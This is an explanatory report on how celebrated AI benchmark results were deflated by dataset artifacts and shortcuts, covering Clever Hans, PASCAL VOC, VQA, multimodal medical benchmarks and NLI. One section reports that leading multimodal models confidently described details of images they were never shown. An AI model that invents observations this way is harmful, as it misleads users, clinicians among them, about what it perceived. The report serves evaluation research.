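# How celebrated AI results were later deflated by artifact discoveries

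## Benchmarks, shortcuts and how an artifact is found

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most claims that a system reads X-rays or translates at a human level rest on benchmark scores. A score is evidence of the ability only if the system could not have earned it another way. In nine well-known cases between 2015 and 2026, critics showed or argued that the system could have, at least in part. Sometimes a telltale word or a hospital's mark on an X-ray gave the answer away, and sometimes the model had already trained on the solutions. The critics used a few methods, some of them older than computing.

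### How a model earns a score

A supervised model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "horse" or "no horse". The developers shuffle the examples and split them into a larger training set and a smaller held-out test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the training labels as often as possible. The developers don't use the test set until training is finished. It guards against one danger, that the model has merely memorised its training photographs.

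The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items the model gets right. It means little without a baseline for comparison. One baseline is the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common labels and 25% with four. When some labels are more common than others, a better baseline is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If one chest X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is right 90% of the time but never detects the disease.

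Medical papers therefore often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A diagnostic model usually outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A perfect model scores 1. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does the program that always says no, however rare the disease is.

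### Why the held-out test misses an artifact

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, 500 show a horse and 500 don't. Most of the horse pictures come from an agency that stamps a watermark in the corner, so the mark appears on 90% of the horse pictures and 5% of the others. A rule that labels a picture "horse" only when it has the watermark, regardless of the animal, would get 450 of the horse pictures and 475 of the others right, an accuracy of 92.5%.

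A careful developer holds out 200 photographs at random. About 90 of the 100 horse pictures among them carry the mark, and about 5 of the other 100, because a random cut gives both parts the same make-up. The rule scores 92.5% again. Its AUC is 0.925, which looks just as respectable. Only photographs with a different pattern of watermarks give it away:

| Test photographs (half horses) | Mark on horses | Mark on others | Accuracy of the watermark rule |
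|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 90% | 5% | 92.5% |
| From a source without watermarks | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mark spread evenly over both classes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mark moved to the other class | 5% | 90% | 7.5% |

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues built a toy example of the problem by training a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. Shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position each distinguished the two equally well. The network relied on position. It easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the objects around.

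Nothing in the training had favoured shape. The algorithm reinforces whatever lowers the error, and a label doesn't specify which features make a picture a star. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that training tends to settle on the easier of two rules, and that an accidental cue can predict the labels better than the real one if it is less noisy. A watermark, for example, varies much less from picture to picture than a horse does.

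### Artifacts, shortcuts, confounders, leakage and contamination

An artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, processed or scored the data and is not part of the ability being tested. The watermark is an artifact whether or not any model uses it. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that succeeds on the test by using an artifact and fails where the artifact is missing. A critic can demonstrate an artifact from the benchmark alone, but has to experiment on a particular model to show that it uses the shortcut.

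The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates misleading correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do) from those that sampling creates, such as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Strictly, only the signature is an artifact, but a model can rely on either. Geirhos and colleagues count both as shortcuts, and one of their examples is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) brings together work on the same problem published under several names.

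A confounder is a variable linked to both the input and the label, so a model can predict the label without the intended evidence. In the invented collection, the confounder is the agency, which stamped the pictures and dealt mostly in horses. In medicine, it is often the hospital. Statisticians usually keep the word for a common cause of two things, while machine-learning papers also use it for the misleading cue itself.

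Leakage means that information about the correct answers reaches the model through data preparation or through overlap between training and test data. If the same photograph appears in both sets, the model can in effect look up its label. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, and sorted it into eight types. They then tried to reproduce studies that predict civil wars. Every paper claiming that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage, and reading the papers would not have exposed any of these errors.

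Contamination is a form of leakage in which a language model's training text contains the test questions or their solutions. New questions from the same source can reveal it, because a model that scored by recalling particular items loses that advantage on them. They would not reveal that a model relies on a watermark, because they carry the same mark.

### Four ways to find an artifact

One way to find an artifact is to remove the part of the input that the task supposedly requires and measure how much of the score remains. A model tested this way is called a partial-input baseline. Geirhos and colleagues mention models that answered questions about a film without access to the film. In language research, hypothesis-only models judge whether one sentence follows from another from the second sentence alone. If a partial-input baseline scores well above the majority-class baseline, the remaining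 input contains clues to the answers. That result alone does not prove that a model with the full input relies on the same clues.

For benchmarks that combine pictures and questions, the usual check for shortcuts is a "blind" run with vision switched off. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) points out that this does not reveal which questions become answerable once a model has learned the test's own regularities. It proposes that, before releasing a benchmark, designers hide the pictures and divide the test set into several parts. They would then train a diagnostic model on all parts but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been scored. This gives a score for the whole benchmark and one for each question, so the designers know which questions to examine.

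A critic who suspects a particular cue can build a challenge set by editing or selecting items so that the cue is equally common under each answer. If a model's score drops to chance on this set, as with the stars and moons, the model was relying almost entirely on the cue. But somebody has to guess the cue first, and balancing one cue leaves any others in place. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, was an attempt to close loopholes in the Turing test, and Geirhos and colleagues report that it had more loopholes than its designers had foreseen.

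Testing on data from elsewhere requires no such guess. Researchers call this external validation when the new data come from a source that supplied none of the training data. A pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals looked much weaker when tested this way. A lower score doesn't prove that a model relied on an artifact, however, because new cameras or different labelling habits can also lower it. The drop is also seldom total. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on AI folklore, cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier trained on one photograph collection, ImageNet, went from 57% to 36% accuracy on another, PASCAL VOC. The classifier had learned a good deal that was specific to ImageNet, along with a good deal that carried over.

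The remaining option is to inspect what the model uses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did so with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the model's output for one picture and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the inputs so that the pixels' shares add up to the output:

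$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the output for picture $\mathbf{x}$, and $R_p$ is pixel $p$'s share of that output. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. A person still has to look at the heatmap and recognise that something is wrong.

Inspection now works fairly well under favourable conditions. For *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five false cues in training sounds, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The researchers' method identified three clearly and reported the fourth, which was wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. Because the researchers had planted the cues, they could check the results against known answers, which a real data set does not come with.

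### Forerunners

Psychologists ran into the problem before computer scientists did. In 1904 a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse in Berlin. The horse, Hans, answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed to do sums, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. On 12 September thirteen people, among them a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report in which they ruled out tricks and, in their opinion, unintentional signs of any familiar kind.

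Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the experiments that followed. When the questioner knew the number on a card, Hans got 98% of 42 trials right. When nobody present could see the card, he got 8% of 49. For sums, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, then 29 of 31 when they repeated the problems with the total known. Hans was then tested in large blinders, and was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of 35 when he could not.

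Hans took his cue from the questioner's posture. He started tapping when people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof after asking a question, and stopped when they jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hiding the questioner amounts to a partial-input test, and signalling at the wrong count separates the cue from the right answer, as moving the watermark to the other class does. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were poorly controlled. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as "unseen", which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs.

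The standard example of the "Clever Hans effect" in machine learning, named after the horse, comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models that scored very well on it, a neural network and a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique. For some horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's decision considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's classification from "car" to "horse".

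According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) traces the discovery of this tag to work from 2016 and 2019, so it was in a public data set for about nine years before it was found. The tag cannot explain the older model's whole score, because four in five horse pictures didn't have it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically, they found that the model also relied on the horse and rider, and on hurdles and other riding scenery.

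The same grouping also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The software padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and the network had learned to use the padding on aeroplane pictures, which was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. The finding bears on a disagreement about scale. Geirhos and colleagues hold that larger data sets rarely get rid of shortcuts, while *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that training on large, varied collections gradually removes them. The network had been trained that way and did ignore the tag, which favours the second view, but it still used the padding.

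The most famous early example, a US Army neural network trained to spot tanks among trees, probably never existed. In the usual version of the story, the network was perfect even on held-out photographs but failed on new ones, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), traced the story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" and gave no source. In their version, the tank pictures were the sunny ones. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

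*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network had learned clouds, shadows or the development of the film. The most likely source is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. By his own later account, he suggested from the audience at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that a network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. There is no known evidence that anyone checked. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a paper in 1964 on a real Army project on tanks in aerial photographs, but it mentions no such failure. Kanal later recalled that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

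### What to record about each case

The tank story has no date, paper or discoverer, so it can't be compared with the nine real cases. For each of those, this report records the date of the claim, the first sign of trouble, the published correction, who found the artifact, and what happened afterwards to the claim and the benchmark. Correction time is measured from the claim to the first published demonstration of the artifact, even if someone raised doubts earlier.

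Hans can serve as a trial entry. The closest thing to a published claim is the report of 12 September 1904, although Stumpf later insisted that its signers had never endorsed a reasoning horse. A problem appeared the same day, when von Osten asked Hans in five trials to calculate with a number that someone else had given the horse in his absence. Hans nearly always tapped the number itself instead of the answer. The session record, which Pfungst reprints, gives a misunderstanding in the instructions as a possible excuse. Stumpf's correction is dated 9 December, 88 days after the first report. Pfungst made the discovery, but he worked with Stumpf, so the correction came partly from one of the original signers. Von Osten never accepted it and kept showing the horse to large crowds.

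## Visual question answering: answers given without the picture

In visual question answering, a system receives a picture and a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and has to return a short answer. In May 2015, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues presented a large benchmark for the task in *VQA*. They wrote that many of the task's challenges had been considered "the holy grail of automatic image understanding". Captioning programs had done well with only a coarse grasp of the scene, and specific questions seemed harder to answer that way.

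### The 2015 benchmark

The 204,721 photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote three questions for each. Under their instructions, workers were supposed to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" able to recognise objects, places and facial expressions, but that anyone looking at the picture could answer easily. They were also supposed to ask only questions that required the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. A second part of the benchmark used 50,000 clip-art scenes, for researchers who wanted to study reasoning without having to recognise real objects.

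An answer earned credit according to how many of the ten workers had given exactly the same one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of workers who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

An answer earned two thirds of full marks if it matched two workers' answers, and full marks if it matched three or more. People who could see the photographs scored 83.3%, falling short of 100% mostly because they disagreed on wording. The best model, which combined one neural network for the photograph with another for the question, scored 58.2%. The team estimated that it performed as well as a child aged 4.74 years. They based this on workers' guesses about how old someone would have to be to answer each question, and warned that these were only perceptions.

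The same paper contained the first evidence that a model could answer many of the questions without the picture. On the part of the test set that the team used to compare models, the best model scored 57.8%, only about seven points more than a version that received just the question, which scored 50.4%. A network that received only the photograph scored 28.1%, slightly less than a program that always answered "yes".

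People who answered without seeing the photograph scored 40.8%, which the team took as evidence that the questions required vision. But a network that also answered without the photograph scored almost ten points higher. The network is very unlikely to have had more common sense than the people, but it had trained on the benchmark's own questions, so it could learn which answers usually went with them and which wording the exact-match scoring favoured.

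### Why the question predicted the answer

The workers were looking at the picture while they wrote, so they asked about what they saw. Few people ask whether there is a clock tower unless one is in view. Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that "yes" was the correct answer to 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many".

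The habit could also make "no" the likely answer. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found 22 questions about the clip-art scenes that began "are there leaves on". Answering "no" to all of them scored 98%, because people asked about leaves when a tree had none.

Some of these patterns reflect facts about the world. Most bananas are yellow, and learning this is useful to a system. The clock tower pattern is strictly an artifact, because it comes from how the workers chose their questions. A question-only score includes both kinds of pattern, so it somewhat overstates the effect of artifacts.

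The paper that introduced the benchmark had already suggested that question-only models might be exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Six months later, in November 2015, *Yin and Yang* analyzed the problem more closely and proposed a first repair. It dealt with yes-or-no questions about the clip-art scenes. A question-only model scored 78.9% on them, while a model of the leading type, which also received the scene, scored 78.5%. The correction came largely from the benchmark's own creators. Two of them, Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, co-wrote *Yin and Yang* and the repairs that followed.

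These scores did not show how a model used a photograph when it had one. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, examined 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 photographs. On 56% of the questions, the basic model gave the same answer for at least half of the photographs; the winner of that year's VQA Challenge did so on 40%. Repeating an answer was often correct, however. Workers had asked "What covers the ground?" only about pictures of snow-covered ground, so a model that used the pictures correctly would also have answered "snow" every time.

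### Two repairs, and a flaw in the second

The answer to each question had to vary from picture to picture. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the benchmark would not have helped, because a model could still learn that questions about clocks go with "yes" and questions about standing men with "no". For the clip-art scenes, Zhang and colleagues had workers edit the scene until the answer flipped, for example by moving the sun out from behind a cloud.

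Nobody could edit photographs that way in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues searched for a second photograph. For each question, a neural network picked the 24 COCO photographs most similar to the original. A worker chose one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten more workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, had about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs, almost twice as many as the original dataset.

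In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues went further with VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped the existing questions by opening words and correct answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If the "What sport" questions with the answer "tennis" went into training, the test set had none of them, so a model that had learned to answer "tennis" to such questions would always be wrong.

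| Model (accuracy, %) | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 | Trained and tested on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Best model of 2015 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| Winner of the 2016 challenge | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 36.3 |

All three models lost between six and seven points when they moved from v1 to v2 without retraining. The second photographs were deliberately similar to the first, which made v2's images harder to interpret and its answers harder to guess. The question-only model lost as much as the others even though it doesn't use the images, so the missing word patterns are enough to explain a drop of that size.

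After training on v2, the 2016 winner recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, partly because it now had about twice as much training data. The question-only model still scored 43.0%, against 24.0% for always answering "yes". Pairing could not have reduced that score to zero, since a model that gives the same answer for both photographs can be right about one of them. The pairing was also incomplete. Workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, typically in cases such as yellow bananas, and in about 9% of cases the second photograph had the same majority answer as the first.

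Accuracy fell much further on VQA-CP. The 2016 winner dropped to 41% on the yes-or-no questions, worse than a coin toss. It still scored 20 points more than the question-only model overall, so it was getting some information from the photographs. But the answer patterns it had learned were strong enough to override much of the visual information it used, or could have used.

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues pointed out that the way VQA-CP was built had introduced a new regularity, in which answers common in training were rare in the test and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignored the photograph and most of the question. It looked up how often each answer had followed the question's opening words in training, inverted those frequencies and used them to draw an answer at random. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on number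 questions, better than any published method they compared, but almost zero on everything else.

Most published methods had exploited the same reversal, by design or by accident. VQA-CP had no official validation set for tuning models, so many teams had tuned theirs on the test set. Teney and colleagues recommended keeping the benchmark but focusing on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

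### Multimodal language models

By 2024 researchers were testing large language models that also accept images, and the new benchmarks had the old weakness. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many test items didn't need the picture and that some items had leaked into the training data. It also introduced MMStar, a benchmark whose items researchers had reviewed one by one. The best of 16 models averaged less than 60% on it. MMMU-Pro, also from 2024, is a stricter version of the college-level benchmark MMMU, without the questions that text-only models could solve.

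That filtering did not last. In March 2026 Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the previous year, GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used MMMU-Pro, two video benchmarks and three medical or microscopy benchmarks. Each model answered the questions with the images, and again with the images removed but the instructions unchanged, so nothing told it that an image was missing. From the two results they calculated a mirage score:

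$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

The models' averages were between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. For every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

These figures need a correction for guessing, which the mirage score doesn't make. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them, which gives a mirage score of 63%. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Above that baseline, the text contributed 22.9 points and the images 28.1, so the images contributed more than the text, reversing the uncorrected comparison. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD consisted of yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores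 80% with images would have a mirage score of 62.5% if it guessed at random without them. Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 got almost half of its above-chance score on MMMU-Pro from text alone, although the benchmark's designers had filtered the questions to prevent this.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model, which they called a "super-guesser", on 100,000 public questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA with the images removed. The original model had been released about nine months before the benchmark. On held-out questions, the trained model outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points. This shows how well a model trained on ReXVQA's questions can answer them from their wording alone. We can infer little about radiologists from the comparison because, like the people in 2015, they had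 not practised on the benchmark's questions.

Models also described images they had not been given, so a detailed description is poor evidence that a model has seen an image. The same team wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, in 20 subject areas, and counted how often a model described visual details without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. All the leading models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

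Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when the image was removed without notice, on all three benchmarks where the team compared the two conditions. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes there is an image, though they did not examine its internals. The model may instead have become more cautious when told the image was missing. Either way, the usual check can miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

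Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, it removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA (on microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (on medical knowledge). Much of that would have happened by chance, since three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58% of a benchmark even if every question needed its image. The remaining questions are also skewed against the models, because the models had guessed wrong on all of them from the text. On what was left of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The team treats the cleaned scores as a way to compare those models and doesn't claim that models never use images.

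### Swapping the picture instead of removing it

As with any partial-input baseline, a high score without images proves that a model can pass the benchmark without them, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. It might use an X-ray when given one, rely on the question's wording otherwise, and reach the same answer both times. To test whether the model uses the image, a researcher has to change what the image shows rather than remove it.

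In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested eight downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five systems received the X-ray and the question. As baselines, two language models received only the question, and an image classifier called RAD-DINO received only the X-ray. For questions about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present, the researchers replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, who had the same status for that finding in one version and the opposite status in the other. They counted how many originally correct answers changed. A system that reads the X-ray should mostly keep its answer in the first version and change it in the second.

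| System | Input | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers changed, same status (%) | Correct answers changed, opposite status (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | X-ray only | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | both | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | both | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | both | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | question only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | both | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
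| Mistral-Small-4-119B | both | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | question only | 40.7 | 0 | 0 |

(RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings.)

Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an X-ray, outscored two systems that did. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. The other, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed its answers about as often when the patient's status stayed the same as when it was reversed, so it was reacting to the change of picture and not to the patient's status. The remaining three multimodal systems did use the X-ray, but each left about half of its originally correct answers unchanged when a new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. The researchers sorted the systems the same way on a second collection of X-rays.

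Removing the image is not enough to tell whether a model uses it. Qwen3-VL-32B reproduced 64% of its correct answers about findings with no X-ray, but the swaps show that its answers followed the patient's status to a considerable degree. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any of these questions without an X-ray, so the test gives no score for it. When the researchers replaced the X-rays with random noise, the three systems that used X-rays said "no" whenever they answered, so their scores depended on how often "no" was right.

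The mix of labels also explains the study's most striking image-free result. MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to nearly every question about a finding, so it scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present. On 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix, it scored 46.4%. For a fairer comparison, the researchers measured balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions whose answers depended on the X-ray. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "yes" and "no" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. By this measure, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points on the questions both answered.

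The swap is an imperfect test because two patients who differ in one finding usually differ in other ways, such as a second illness or a tube in the chest, and a system might respond to those instead. The researchers therefore also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers given by the three multimodal systems that used X-rays, while blacking out an equally large area in a corner changed 10% or less, so some of their answers did depend on the marked region. The answers that stayed the same are harder to interpret, because radiologists could often answer correctly from evidence outside that region. Two who read masked X-rays changed 38% and 13% of their own correct answers.

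Those two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a set of 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. On a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "yes" every time.

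## Natural language inference: labels predicted from one of two sentences

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how the meanings of two sentences relate. Given a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", a system has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The correct label depends on both sentences. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from the sentence about the dogs but not from one about a couch. Yet on the two best-known NLI benchmarks, models did better than guessing when the premise was hidden, much as visual question answering models had when the photograph was hidden.

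### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, August 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. It had 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier collection of its kind. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three alternative captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the three new ones became hypotheses, already labeled.

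Bowman and colleagues checked about a tenth of the pairs by having four more workers label each one. In 98% of cases, at least three of the five people agreed. This showed that the labels were mostly right, but checking pairs one at a time cannot reveal a pattern that runs through thousands of them. The team had noted some spurious patterns of this kind in an earlier benchmark, SICK, which they attributed to its partly automated construction, and they presented SNLI's human-written sentences as an advantage.

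Bowman et al. (2015) called NLI "an ideal testing ground for theories of semantic representation", because nearly all questions about meaning come down to entailment and contradiction. Their best models scored about 78% on their dataset, SNLI. By April 2017 the leading models were within a few points of human accuracy, and Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced a harder benchmark, MultiNLI, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They argued that the only difficult machine-learning problem a model had to solve to succeed at NLI was representing what sentences mean.

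The premises in MultiNLI's 433,000 pairs came from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the September 11 attacks. ESIM, a leading model, scored 86.7% on SNLI but 72.2% on MultiNLI. The wider range of premises had made the task harder, but the 387 workers who wrote the hypotheses followed nearly the same instructions as those used for SNLI.

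### Why the hypothesis gave away the label

Someone who has to write thousands of true, possible and false sentences will soon develop habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, illustrated them with two examples, one from SNLI itself and one from the instructions to its workers:

| | Bamboo seller (from SNLI) | Two dogs (from the instructions) |
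|---|---|---|
| Premise | A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

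A worker can easily write something certainly true by making the caption vaguer, so that a woman and two men become "at least three people" and a guitar becomes an "instrument". For something that might be true, the worker can add a purpose or a detail that the caption doesn't mention. For something false, the worker can add "not" or "nobody", or describe an activity that rules out the one in the caption, as sleeping almost always does. Cats were common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

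The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true caption replaced the dogs with "animals", dropped the number and put the scene "outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most characteristic of entailment in SNLI. The example of a possible caption added a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues found the characteristic words by calculating the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class:

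$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word}, \cdot)\; p(\cdot, \text{class})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the word and the label occurring together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent. A word equally common under all three labels has a PMI of 0. If the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs only in contradictions has the maximum PMI, log 3. A word that occurred only once in the corpus would also have the maximum PMI, so the researchers added 100 to every count, which moves rare words down the list.

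None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so a classifier had to rely on many different words to score well. It could also use length, since neutral hypotheses had a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers apparently wrote many of the entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

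In *Natural Language Inference*, a set of slides for his Stanford course, Potts counts negation as an artifact. He accepts that English speakers use negation to contradict each other, which could be a reason to consider it part of the ability that NLI tests. But people would have no trouble with a dataset in which negation appeared with the other labels ("Some turtles walk" does not contradict "No turtles fly"), while a model that had learned to treat "no" as a sign of contradiction would.

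### What the premise-blind classifiers scored

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. They then divided each test set in two. Items that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise were "Easy", and the rest were "Hard". They tested three leading models with both sentences, and DIIN, a neural network, did best:

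| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI, genres seen in training | MultiNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| DIIN, all items | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DIIN, Easy items | 93.4 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| DIIN, Hard items | 72.7 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

On SNLI, fastText beat the majority-class baseline by 32.7 points using only the hypothesis, while DIIN beat it by 52.2. Cues in the hypothesis could therefore account for up to 63% of DIIN's gain on SNLI, and for about 44% on MultiNLI's familiar genres. These figures support the researchers' conclusion that the success of NLI models "has been overestimated".

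They also concluded that the models relied heavily on the artifacts, which is harder to establish with this method. If DIIN had used only the cues that fastText used, it would have scored zero on the Hard items, but it scored 72.7%. The gap between the Easy and Hard scores suggests that the cues helped, but some Hard items were probably hard for other reasons, such as a debatable label.

The researchers also could not repair the benchmark by deleting the Easy items. If they removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a new clue to the label. Deletion would also remove sound examples, such as those from which a model learns that a dog is an animal.

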